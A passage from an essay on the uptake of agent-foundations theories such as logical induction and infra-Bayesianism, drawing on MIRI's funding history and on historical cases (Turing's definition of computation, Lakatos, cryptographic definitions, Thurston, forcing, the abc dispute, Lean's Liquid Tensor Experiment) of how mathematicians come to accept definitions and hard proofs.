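Logical induction is easy to explain because people can understand and use its rule without learning how the paper constructs the market. The rule extends an old argument for ordinary probability, that your beliefs are faulty if someone can sell you a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. A listener who knows that argument can learn the rule in one more sentence, then derive consequences by inventing a trader, as in the examples above. Infra-Bayesianism has no equivalent shortcut, because a reader has to understand why the obvious way of updating fails before the theory's main objects make sense.

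The short versions don't go through the proofs. *Logical induction incomplete*, a companion meant to cover the whole paper in detail, still has "incomplete" in its title. The short versions also don't make the idea's importance obvious. The presenter of a Computerphile video, whose captions VoiceTube reproduces, wanted to show why the paper was "cool" but admitted that its connection to AI safety isn't immediately clear. Someone can therefore understand the idea without seeing why it's relevant.

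A few people have built on the theory. *Market Logic I* sums it up as "build a prediction market" and examines what happens without the assumption of classical logic. In the four grades of use, this counts as extending the idea. Applying it is harder because the algorithm is far too slow to run.

### Dewey's estimate and the second grant

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the part of the agenda that tries to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making. His assessment is a better test than the reviews of whether poor understanding holds these ideas back, because by then he had gone over the material with MIRI for another year.

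Dewey summarised MIRI's case as follows. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason, its designers will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so they should work out the account first. Soares called this a decent summary, though he would have reworded the claim about small mistakes. Dewey could therefore state MIRI's argument to MIRI's satisfaction, and he agreed with much of it.

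Even so, he thought a mature version of this research had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if hardly anyone did other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the alternatives. Among these alternatives, he favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also thought good basic science should have attracted more supporters among AI researchers.

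Dewey considered whether poor communication explained the lack of supporters. He thought it did in philosophy, where MIRI's work on decision theory seemed to him an important advance that philosophers had mostly ignored. He had spoken to a few philosophers who had studied it seriously and thought well of it. On his account, poor communication was only a minor factor among AI researchers. He had found no similar group among them, and the 2016 reviewers had described the papers accurately. He still wanted the research to continue at about its existing size, partly because few other funders would support it if it turned out to matter.

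The same year, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was two and a half times the first one and not far short of the sum Open Philanthropy had rejected. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing so excited about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then funded several other AI safety groups. Its advisers, on balance, remained sceptical of the research.

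This fits the idea that the earlier results had been too weak. A stronger theorem, in a much longer paper, achieved more than the conversations about the agenda had. It also fits the idea that people hesitate because they are unsure the theory will prove useful, since one trusted reader's opinion made such a difference. Suppose a theory takes 200 hours to learn and has a 10% chance of proving useful. A researcher who learns theories like this one will spend an average of 2,000 hours, about a working year, for each useful one. An explainer that halves the learning time would cut this to 1,000 hours, and so would a result that raises the chance to 20%. For a theory that already has a short version, such a result may be easier to achieve.

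### After language models

The doubts of 2016 came before the move towards language models, which may have added to them. Open Philanthropy's advisers had agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems all use deep learning, and nobody built them from a theory of ideal reasoning. MIRI's reason for leaving the field in 2024, that technical work was too slow, also concerned whether the work would help, not whether people understood it.

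One of the 2016 objections is less convincing now. An adviser had suggested that people might build AI tools "that aren't agents at all". Plaat, Van Duijn and colleagues, in a survey of language models that reason, act and interact, report that these models can increasingly act as agents in the world, and that people use them this way in medicine, logistics and finance. Questions about how an agent should plan, or predict copies of itself, now apply to products that people use. The existing theories may not answer these questions, because a language model's behavior comes from training, and it may act like an agent without resembling any agent in the theorems.

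Altair's 2025 defence of theory without experiments relied on this gap, but a sceptic could use the same gap as a reason to work on something else. The commenter who wanted tests on current models was asking for roughly what Dewey wanted in 2017, when he said it would be very informative to try applying such theories to existing systems. The condensation experiments of April 2026 are a step in that direction, but they did not predict or fix a fault in GPT-2.

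Dewey had suggested AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a test case for theories of logical uncertainty. The rules of Go already determine who wins from any position with perfect play, but AlphaGo has to guess because the full calculation is too long. A language model that estimates whether its code will pass a test before running it is in the same situation. Researchers could ask it for the probability that a program prints 0 and, separately, for the probability that it prints 1, and see whether a trader could profit from the answers. But that check needs only the old argument about bets that are certain to lose. Logical induction would have to predict something more, such as which patterns a model learns to respect first, and it can't do that yet because it sets no deadlines for learning them.

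## How do mathematicians decide that a new definition is the right one?

The outside reviewers of MIRI's papers found gaps in some of the proofs, and MIRI posted corrections. The reviewers had no similar way to settle whether the definitions were good. A proof starts from stated assumptions, and reviewers can check whether each step follows, so even someone who finds a theorem pointless can agree that its proof is correct. But no proof can show that an ideal reasoner is one whose prices no efficient trader can exploit, because "ideal reasoner" had no exact meaning before it was defined that way.

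Mathematicians have agreed on exact definitions for many vague ideas, but they don't always give this work much credit. In *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010), a theoretical computer scientist could not imagine the main conferences accepting a paper that contained only a new definition, but thought perhaps they should.

### What is a calculation?

People have used methods of calculation since before Euclid, and for most of that time nobody needed to define what a method was, because someone who had one could simply show it. The need arose in the 1920s, when David Hilbert asked for a method that could decide whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. Proving that no such method exists requires a definition that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

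The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the informal idea of an effective method. Such a method consists of finitely many exact instructions and reaches its result in finitely many steps. A person could carry it out with pencil and paper, without any insight or ingenuity, but "insight" and "ingenuity" are vague terms.

One early candidate for a definition of computable functions, the primitive recursive functions, was too narrow. A primitive recursive function builds each value from the one before, as when we get 3 × 5 by adding 3 to 3 × 4. Addition, multiplication and powers all fit this pattern. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that doesn't, although anyone could in principle calculate it by following a mechanical rule. One version uses a list of ever faster-growing operations (addition, multiplication, powers, repeated powers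 and so on) and applies the *n*th operation to *n* and *n*. The first three values are 1 + 1 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4 and 3³ = 27, and the fourth has more than 10¹⁵³ digits. The function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive one.

Around March 1934 Alonzo Church suggested to Kurt Gödel that the calculable functions are the "λ-definable" ones, whose values come from a certain process of repeated substitution. Church's student Stephen Kleene had shown that a great many functions are λ-definable. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He thought it might be better to state the accepted properties of calculation as axioms and work from those.

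Gödel had defined the general recursive functions that year as a wider class than the primitive recursive ones. Church then switched to this class and announced the new proposal in April 1935. Church and Kleene also proved that the general recursive functions are the same as the λ-definable functions. Robert Soare writes in *The History and Concept of Computability* that Gödel remained unconvinced, even though the definition was now his own and much of the evidence for it relied on a technique he had invented.

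Soare explains what was wrong with Church's argument. Church reasoned correctly that if every step of a calculation is recursive, then the whole calculation is too, but he assumed that every step is recursive without giving a reason. Someone who doubts that the definition covers all calculations can equally doubt that it covers all steps.

### A person with pencil and paper

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, began by asking what a person can do in a single step of a calculation. "Computer" was then the job title of people who did calculations.

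The person can use only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. They can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. They have finitely many relevant states of mind. In one step they change at most one symbol or move their attention a limited distance. What they do depends only on their state of mind and the symbols in view.

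The part about states of mind looks the most doubtful, so Turing also gave an argument that avoids it. After every step, the person could write a note with instructions for carrying out the next step and writing the next note. The notes and the symbols on the paper would then contain everything needed to continue.

A very simple machine can do the work of such a person. It has a paper tape divided into squares, looks at one square at a time, and follows a finite table of instructions. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever:

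| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | Print 0, then move one square right | q2 |
| q2 | Move one square right | q3 |
| q3 | Print 1, then move one square right | q4 |
| q4 | Move one square right | q1 |

The machine starts in state q1 on a blank tape. After going through the table once, it has produced 0, a blank, 1 and another blank, and is back in q1, so the pattern repeats. If we put a point in front of the digits and read them in binary, 0.010101… is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, so the machine computes one third. It leaves every second square blank because longer calculations need room for rough notes that the machine can later erase.

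The square in view is blank in both q1 and q3, so only the state determines whether the machine prints 0 or 1. Turing also gave a version with one state, which reads the last digit it printed, moves two squares right and prints the other digit. The first version uses its state to keep track of its place, while the second uses the tape. Similarly, a limit on states of mind doesn't much restrict what a person can calculate, because they can write more down instead.

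### Why Turing persuaded Gödel

Turing admitted that all arguments for such a definition are ultimately "appeals to intuition". He offered three kinds: the analysis of the person calculating, a proof that his definition agrees with a different one, and a collection of numbers that his machines can compute, including π, *e* and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. An appendix outlined a proof that his definition also agrees with Church's. Other people later proposed quite different definitions, which all picked out the same functions.

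Church already had two definitions that agreed, so agreement can't be what convinced Gödel. The logician Georg Kreisel later asked of such agreement, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" The primitive recursive functions show that such an error is possible. They also have several equivalent descriptions, but none of them covers Ackermann's function, which is computable.

Gödel wrote in 1968 that he had been "completely convinced only by Turing's paper". A remark by Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, helps explain why. Gandy said that Turing had outlined a proof that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate under certain conditions. A reader therefore only has to decide whether those conditions correctly describe someone calculating by rote, which is much easier than judging the definition as a whole.

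Mathematicians still have to use their judgement. Several logicians have since derived versions of the Church–Turing thesis from axioms, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a proof convinces only people who accept the axioms. Gödel later objected that the mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might not stay finite. Soare answers that such thinking, if it exists, would not be mechanical, so it would not be a counterexample to a definition of mechanical calculation.

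Emil Post, who had independently described a similar machine in 1936, thought Church's proposal was a working hypothesis that people should keep checking, and that Church should not have called it a definition. Soare prefers "definition" and argues that other definitions began in the same way. Descartes thought nobody could know how the length of a curve relates to that of a straight line. Today's definition of a curve's length uses chains of straight segments with their corners on the curve. For a circle of diameter 1, a chain of 6 equal segments has length 3, 12 segments give about 3.106 and 24 give about 3.133. The limit, π, is by definition the length of the circle. Every chain is shorter than the curve, so someone could ask why the true length isn't greater than the limit. Students who learn the definition rarely ask this, because they don't see it as a claim that could be wrong.

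### The cube and the picture frame

Counterexamples can change a definition over many years. Imre Lakatos described this in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue published in the 1960s. A teacher and students argue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. They have noticed that the number of vertices minus edges plus faces always seems to be 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Then someone suggests a square picture frame with mitred corners. It has four faces at the front, four at the back, four around the outside and four around the hole, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

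The class could give up the formula or deny that the frame is a polyhedron, a move Lakatos called "monster-barring". One student proposes that for a real polyhedron, every point in space lies on some plane that meets the solid in a single polygon. A point in the middle of the frame's hole fails this test, because any plane through it meets the frame in two separate polygons or a ring. The proposal excludes the frame, but that is its only purpose.

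A more cautious response is to restrict the formula to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. But this excludes some solids that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block, which gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

Lakatos preferred to go through the proof and find the step where the counterexample fails. For a cube, Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof starts by removing one face, which leaves 8 vertices − 12 edges + 5 faces = 1. We then stretch the rest flat as if it were rubber and draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1 (8 − 17 + 10). Next we take away the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

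The frame fails at the second step, because it can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. A small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face fails at the third. It gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, because the top of the larger cube is now a ring, and a line drawn across a ring doesn't divide it in two. The proof thus supplies two conditions, both of which the L-shaped block meets: the solid must stretch flat once a face is removed, and no face can have a hole in it.

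Mathematicians eventually stopped treating the frame as an exception. For a solid with *h* holes through it and no holes in its faces, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2 − 2*h*, so a frame, which has one hole, should give 0. The value 2 is specific to solids without holes, though it had seemed to apply to polyhedra in general. Lakatos rearranged the history to make his argument clearer and put much of the real history in footnotes, so his dialogue is better evidence of how such reasoning can go than of how often it goes that way.

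### Definitions that earn their place

A definition can have no counterexamples and still be useless. In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, the philosopher Jamie Tappenden asks what mathematicians mean when they call a definition "natural" or "proper". One of his examples is the prime number. Schoolchildren learn that a prime is a number other than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A prime can also be defined as a number other than 1 that, whenever it divides a product, divides at least one of the numbers multiplied. The number 6 is not prime, because it divides 4 × 9 = 36 but neither 4 nor 9. The two definitions agree for ordinary whole numbers.

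They come apart in the larger system of numbers $a + b\sqrt{-5}$, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Here

$$6 = 2 \times 3 = (1 - \sqrt{-5})(1 + \sqrt{-5}).$$

The number 2 divides 6 but neither of the two factors on the right, since half of $1 + \sqrt{-5}$ is not in the system, so it fails the second description. It still meets the first, because its only factors are itself and 1, apart from changes of sign. Number theorists had to decide which property "prime" should mean. They chose the second, because the most important facts about primes turned out to depend on it, and they call the first "irreducible".

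Tappenden's other main example looks artificial at first. Given two different odd primes, such as 5 and 11, we can ask whether some square leaves the same remainder as 5 on division by 11, and whether some square leaves the same remainder as 11 on division by 5. Both answers are yes here, since 4² = 16 leaves 5 on division by 11, and 1² and 11 both leave 1 on division by 5. The law of quadratic reciprocity is that the two answers match unless both primes leave 3 on division by 4, in which case they differ. With 3 and 7, for example, no square leaves 3 on division by 7, but 1² leaves the same remainder as 7 on division by 3.

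The Legendre symbol $\left(\frac{n}{p}\right)$ is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as *n* on division by *p*, −1 if none does, and 0 if *p* divides *n*. With it, the law needs only one line:

$$\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) = (-1)^{(p-1)(q-1)/4}.$$

Tappenden argues that the symbol is useful for much more than shortening a sentence by hiding the separate cases inside a definition. He compares a definition that does only that to a "unified theory" of milkshakes and Saturn, which one could get by inventing a word for anything that is either. The Legendre symbol respects multiplication. For example, neither 3 nor 5 leaves the same remainder as a square when divided by 7, but their product, 15, does, just as (−1) × (−1) = 1. The symbol also reduced the eight cases in one proof of the law to two. Most importantly, when mathematicians found a far more general law that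 covers cubes and higher powers, its central function turned out to include the Legendre symbol as a special case.

Finding that law took nearly 200 years, so nobody could have told from the definition alone how good it was, and its inventor could not have shown a sceptic the best evidence for it. Tappenden's standard is also demanding. Every definition has infinitely many consequences, so a good one must help to explain something people already wanted to understand.

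### Defining a secure cipher

Before 1982, cryptographers designed ciphers and tried to break them, and the only reason to trust one was that clever people had failed to break it. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali then defined what it means for encryption to keep a message private. In one common form of the definition, an attacker chooses two messages of the same length and receives an encrypted copy of one of them. The encryption is secure if no efficient attacker can guess which one much more than half the time.

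This means that a secure public-key encryption method must use some randomness, so that the same message gives a different result each time. Anyone can encrypt a message in public-key encryption, so if the same message always gave the same result, the attacker could encrypt both messages, compare, and be right every time.

*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) credits Goldwasser and Micali with turning an art into a science. They proved that their definition of security was equivalent to others that looked very different, and then proved that a particular method met it if a standard assumption about computation held. Thousands of papers followed the same pattern. According to *Psst—It's The Definition*, they won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, mostly for the "right" definition and not for a deep theorem, even though the definition had needed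 some work after their first paper.

Rogaway concluded from experience that first attempts at complex definitions usually contain mistakes or poor choices, but that good definitions are valuable anyway. He and Mihir Bellare had defined what it means for two parties to agree securely on a secret key, in terms of whether an attacker can tell the real key from a random one. Charles Rackoff then found an example that met the definition but was not secure enough for some uses of the key. The problem came from a rule that the attacker's attempt to tell the keys apart had to be its last action, so Bellare and Rogaway removed the rule.

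Definitions can also expose mistakes in other people's work. Practitioners had long wanted encryption that both hides a message and shows that nobody has tampered with it. They assumed they could just do both, and nobody defined the combined goal until about 2000. When the US National Security Agency later released a method for it, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another team broke it too. Rogaway thought the agency's cryptographers had missed the flaw because they lacked the definition.

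Rogaway judges a definition mainly by how many people use it and whether they say interesting things with it, and writes that definitions are "best evaluated retrospectively". But one of his examples is a reason to be wary of counting users. Many researchers worked on protocols by which two parties each prove that they are present, a goal Rogaway found nearly pointless because it doesn't help either party continue the conversation. He noticed that this lack of purpose bothered people less than it should.

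Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, says that cryptographers invent definitions rather than discover them. He seems to disagree with Tappenden only because the two were writing about different things. How the number 2 behaves among the numbers $a + b\sqrt{-5}$ doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, whereas a definition of security depends on which attacks people want to prevent. Definitions of agency are probably partly discovered and partly invented, since researchers want them to describe minds in general and also to be useful for making AI safe.

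### Testing the definitions of agent foundations

These cases suggest four tests for a definition. It should give the expected answers in familiar cases, agree with definitions that people reached in other ways, lead to new theorems worth having, and survive attempts to find counterexamples. In his paper, Turing also argues for his definition directly from the thing it defines, rather than from other definitions.

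The theories do fairly well on familiar cases. Logical induction's probability for each possible value of a distant digit of π settles near 10%. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis that contains only one probability distribution behaves like an ordinary Bayesian one. Condensation puts the topic of three words where a person would. But the researchers chose these cases themselves, and there are few others that everyone accepts. Turing could point to π and *e*, which everybody already agreed were calculable. Nobody has a comparable list of agents, and people disagree about whether a thermostat or a language model counts as one.

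Infra-Bayesianism has the best claim to independent support, because Gilboa and Schmeidler, economists with different aims, had reached an equivalent update rule 27 years earlier. Condensation and natural latents also reach similar conclusions by different routes, but both come from the same small community, so Kreisel's question about systematic error is harder to dismiss.

The central theorem of the infra-Bayesian problem sheet derives worst-case reasoning from conditions on how someone values payoffs. It is the kind of theorem Gandy saw in Turing's paper, so a reader has to judge only the conditions. But these are less obvious than Turing's claim that people can't take in a long row of nines at a glance. One condition is, roughly, that hedging between two payoffs is never worse than the average of the two. The newsletter writer who asked why an agent should assume the worst could also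 ask why it should satisfy this condition.

Agent foundations has produced many new theorems, particularly about factored spaces, but Tappenden would ask what they explain. Matolcsi made a similar complaint about infra-Bayesianism. So far, most of the theorems answer questions that arose within the theories themselves.

Researchers' responses to counterexamples vary as much as those of Lakatos's students. Kosoy excluded Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which resembles restricting the formula to convex solids, although she had a reason besides saving the theory. Ogren, by contrast, changed infra-Bayesian physicalism so that computations could have negative value. Eisenstat came closer to what Lakatos recommended by using the example of points on a coloured shape to find a more general definition of almost perfect condensation.

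Cryptography also suggests a way to deal with the complaint that logical induction sets no deadlines. Early cryptographic definitions had a similar problem, because they required an attacker's advantage to become negligible as keys grew longer but set no limit for a key of any particular length. Rogaway and Bellare instead measured a particular attacker's advantage against a particular method and left users to decide how large an advantage was acceptable. They found that they could usually calculate these figures from the old proofs. The same change would be harder for logical induction, because the bounds for its algorithm are poor, but it would address what the advisers wanted to know.

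Defenders of these theories can fairly reply that the theories are young. Logical induction is ten years old, infra-Bayesianism is six, and the paper on condensation appeared only last year. The Legendre symbol would have looked like just an abbreviation at that age. Turing's definition convinced Gödel quickly, but it described computation, which people had been doing for more than two thousand years. The field also has few people looking for theorems and counterexamples, so ten years of its work amount to much less than ten years of work in cryptography.

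Some definitions can be tested quickly. Goldwasser and Micali presented their definition with a method that met it, and Rogaway used a definition to break a cipher in less than a day. A definition in agent foundations could pass a similar test by revealing a flaw that the designers of a proposed safety method had missed.

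## What happens in mathematics when few people can follow a result?

The geometer William Thurston believed that he had driven other mathematicians out of a field by proving theorems in it too quickly. He told the story in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1994), where he argued that the purpose of mathematicians is to advance human understanding and that theorems are only part of this.

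Foliations are ways to divide a space into layers, as pages divide a closed book. The field was popular when Thurston took it up as a graduate student. He soon proved several major theorems, including one establishing exactly which spaces can have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped studying the subject, and Thurston moved on too, though he thought plenty of interesting and approachable questions remained.

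Thurston blamed his papers for part of this. They relied on background he had picked up from other people, which had no standard written form, so newcomers found the proofs very hard to learn. They also contained cryptic hints that mystified most readers, such as the remark that a certain quantity measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. The other cause was that he had assumed his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for proving some of the theorems.

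### The second attempt

Thurston worked differently in his next subject, three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class of spaces. Most topologists knew little about hyperbolic geometry, the most important of these geometries, and took a while to understand what the conjecture meant or why it mattered.

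William Thurston began sending out the notes for his graduate course, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people. Readers ran seminars on the notes and typically told him that the notes were beautiful but that one section had taken the seminar three weeks. At a summer workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts. For other parts the reverse was true, and there were some that nobody there could have followed within an hour.

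Thurston spent most of his effort on teaching the concepts and was slow to publish proofs. When he published papers containing the main parts of the proof, he got almost no feedback. He thought the strategy had worked, because many mathematicians now understood the subject well enough to work in it, and some had found proofs of their own.

This is Thurston's own recollection, and he had a reason to tell it this way. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had called for a clearer separation between speculation and proof. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), they used Thurston's theorem as a bad example, complaining that he gave beautiful but insufficient hints and never fully published the proof. They thought this had held up other people's work in geometry, whereas Thurston blamed finished proofs for driving people out of foliations. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*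 (Jaffe and Quinn, 1994), they agreed that he had found real weaknesses in how mathematicians communicate, but felt he had avoided the subject of "truth in advertising" and the need to get proofs into the written record.

Thurston gives no figures for students or papers in either field, and his behaviour was not the only difference between the two cases. He was much better known by the time of the second, and the new subject drew on about ten existing theories, each with its own experts. Counting dissertations on foliations by year could test part of the story.

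Thurston doubted that anyone would prove the full conjecture by extending his own proof, and Grigori Perelman did use a very different method when he proved it in 2002 and 2003. Perelman's papers were terse, but Thurston had helped to create an audience that could work out the details, and several teams wrote them up within about three years. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) uses Thurston's foliations story to argue that mathematicians choose problems partly because they expect a "contact of minds" with people who will understand the answer. Thurston went further in a 2010 comment, writing that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians" (reproduced in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, 2019).

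### Open exposition problems

Many set theorists use a method called forcing, which most other mathematicians find mysterious. *A beginner's guide to forcing* (Chow, 2007) calls it an "open exposition problem". By analogy with an open research problem, this is a subject that nobody has explained well enough for every step to seem natural and for students to feel they could have found it themselves.

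Paul Cohen invented forcing in 1963 and used it to show that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor had shown that there are more infinite strings of 0s and 1s than whole numbers, and the continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set has a size between the two. Kurt Gödel had already shown that the axioms can't refute it. Both results rely on the usual assumption that the axioms don't contradict themselves.

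The rotations of a die form a group in which the order of two operations matters, so the axioms for groups don't imply that order is irrelevant. Cohen similarly needed a "universe" that obeys the axioms of set theory but contains a set whose size is between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers.

He started with a universe $M$ that is countable from outside, meaning that all its members can be listed. Some sets are uncountable inside $M$ because the lists of their members are not in $M$. Many infinite strings of 0s and 1s are missing from $M$ too. He then took a set that is, inside $M$, two sizes larger than the set of whole numbers, and made a table with one row for each of its members. He filled each row with a different infinite string of 0s and 1s and added the table to $M$. The enlarged universe then seems to have too many strings for the continuum hypothesis to hold.

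A carelessly chosen table could contain a coded list that counts the set we used for the rows, which would then no longer be large. Cohen therefore built the table from finite pieces and kept track of what each piece forces to be true. Suppose a finite piece fills the first five places of two rows identically. It can't force the rows to be equal, because a larger piece can still put a 0 in the sixth place of one row and a 1 in the other. Cohen's table meets every requirement describable in $M$ that every finite piece can be extended to meet, so all its rows differ. Cohen used the same method to show that the enlarged universe obeys the axioms and that the large set stays large.

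Chow thought existing textbooks let readers check the theorems and soon use forcing to prove results of their own, but gave them no sense of how an ordinary person might have thought of it. In the report's four grades of use, these readers could compute, apply and extend without finding the method clear. Evidently, people can adopt a badly explained method if they have the right training and a supply of questions it can answer.

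The difficulty of explaining forcing seems to keep out people who don't already know set theory. Easwaran (2007) complained in *A Cheerful Introduction to Forcing and the Continuum Hypothesis* that every account he had seen either assumed a good deal of set theory or left out how the method works. Examples are also harder to provide than in most subjects. A course on groups can begin with several small groups, but Chow points out that no finite universe satisfies the axioms of set theory and that infinite ones are hard to exhibit.

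The problem may be more solved for some readers than for others. *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (2022) describes how its author started with an advanced textbook, probably the wrong choice for self-study, and then found a short book by Nik Weaver written for mathematicians in other fields. Reading it a couple of times "made everything clear". Chow's definition doesn't allow for this, because it treats an explanation as either solving the problem or not, whatever the reader already knows.

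### The abc conjecture

Set theorists soon accepted that Cohen's proof was correct. In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, but mathematicians could not follow it or agree on whether it was correct.

The conjecture itself is easy to state. Take two whole numbers with no common factor and add them, so that $a + b = c$. Let $d$ be the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$, counting each prime once. For $4 + 11 = 15$, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so $d$ is 330, much larger than $c$. Exceptions need numbers built from high powers of small primes. For $3 + 125 = 128$, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so $d$ is 30 and $c$ is about $30^{1.43}$. As O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it, the conjecture is that for every $\epsilon > 0$, only finitely many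 cases have

$$c > d^{\,1+\epsilon}.$$

A proof would have many consequences. For example, suppose $x^n + y^n = z^n$, where $n$ is at least 4 and the numbers have no common factor. The primes involved all divide $x$, $y$ or $z$, so $d$ is less than $z^3$, and $c = z^n$ is more than $d^{4/3}$. Any such solution is therefore an exception for $\epsilon = 1/3$, and there can be only finitely many of them. (Andrew Wiles had proved by other means that there are none.)

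Mochizuki's four papers ran to more than 500 pages and relied on a new theory with its own vocabulary, which he had developed largely alone. Three months later, O'Neil argued that he had not yet proved anything, because a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and whoever claims a proof is responsible for convincing them. Mochizuki thought that readers first had to study the theory at length, and he rarely travelled to explain it.

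Other people organised workshops to explain the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute held one in Oxford in December 2015, which Mochizuki joined by video, and a longer one followed in Kyoto in July 2016. Brian Conrad, a number theorist who attended the Oxford workshop, reported that the background lectures were useful but that the talks on the new theory were overloaded with definitions and notation, with too little illustration of what they were for. The workshops led a few more people, mostly in Mochizuki's circle, to say they understood the proof, but those people couldn't get others to understand it.

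In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Their report, *Why abc Is Still a Conjecture*, located the problem in one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. That step compares sizes measured on several copies of the number line. Scholze and Stix argued that if you match up the copies consistently, certain factors disappear and the remaining inequality is empty. As a loose comparison, 3 yards and 9 feet are the same length. Someone who confuses the units might conclude that 3 equals 9, when the measurements show only that a length equals itself.

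Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood him. He said they had merged copies of mathematical objects that the proof has to keep separate, and so had refuted only their own simplified version. Scholze and Stix didn't think those distinctions made any difference. Both sides published their accounts, and the discussion had at least narrowed the dispute from 500 pages to one step.

The dispute continued after publication. *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, a journal at Mochizuki's own institute, accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. Scholze repeated the objection in a published review in 2021. In 2024 Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona offered a repaired version of the argument, but both Mochizuki and Scholze rejected it. The two sides still disagreed at the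 start of 2026. A separate proof of the conjecture, by a person or an AI, would show that the conjecture is true but not that Mochizuki had proved it.

Scholze and Stix got private lessons from the author, the best explanation anyone could hope for, and still came away with a specific objection, which suggests that bad explanation was not the whole problem. But it did prolong the dispute. Outsiders took almost six years to state their doubts about a particular line in public detail, and few people since have known the theory well enough to judge the reply.

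### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Two years after the Kyoto meeting, Scholze was worried about a proof of his own. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding the part of mathematics that combines algebra with ideas of closeness and continuity. Their new theory could handle ordinary real numbers only if a theorem about what they called liquid vector spaces was true. Roughly, the theorem is that a family of possible obstructions vanishes. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof and thought the theorem might be his most important. But he wasn't entirely sure the proof was right, and he suspected nobody else had gone through the details. Study groups had tended to accept the theorem and skip the proof.

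In December 2020 he published a challenge on the blog of the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use a proof assistant called Lean. Users write definitions and proofs in an exact language, and Lean checks that every step follows. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists some of the theorems that people have checked this way, including the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, which Thomas Hales himself proved. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of his proof, and Hales then led an effort of more than a decade to have computers check it.

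Scholze asked for the same kind of check. Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers, who wrote a "blueprint" that divided the proof into small steps and linked each one to its Lean code. Anyone could take on a step without understanding the whole proof. The group finished checking the part that had worried Scholze most by the end of May 2021 and the full theorem in July 2022, and found the proof essentially correct.

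Commelin also found that a more elementary construction could replace one piece of advanced theory in the proof. The group had to formalise a good deal of geometry about convex shapes, which have no dents, and this made Scholze realise that the proof worked by turning a problem about dented shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the whole numbers. He said he had not understood this when he issued the challenge. He had also been unable to keep all the parts of the argument in his head at once, and Lean reduced the load on his memory, much as a worked example does for a beginner.

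A proof assistant can't check that a definition means what people think it means. If someone had defined "liquid" wrongly, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong theorem. So the group added a folder of examples showing that the formal versions of the real numbers and other objects behave as mathematicians expect. A visitor who couldn't read the proof could read the examples and decide whether to believe the statement.

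Lean might not have ended the abc dispute in the same way, though Mochizuki himself wrote favourably about using it in 2025. Scholze and Clausen's proof already divided into steps that strangers could translate, and the volunteers could ask Scholze whenever they got stuck. A translator of Corollary 3.12, however, would first have to write down exactly which copies are the same, which is the point in dispute. That might be a good reason to try, since anyone making an honest attempt would have to commit to one side's reading.

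### Proofs that arrive before their readers

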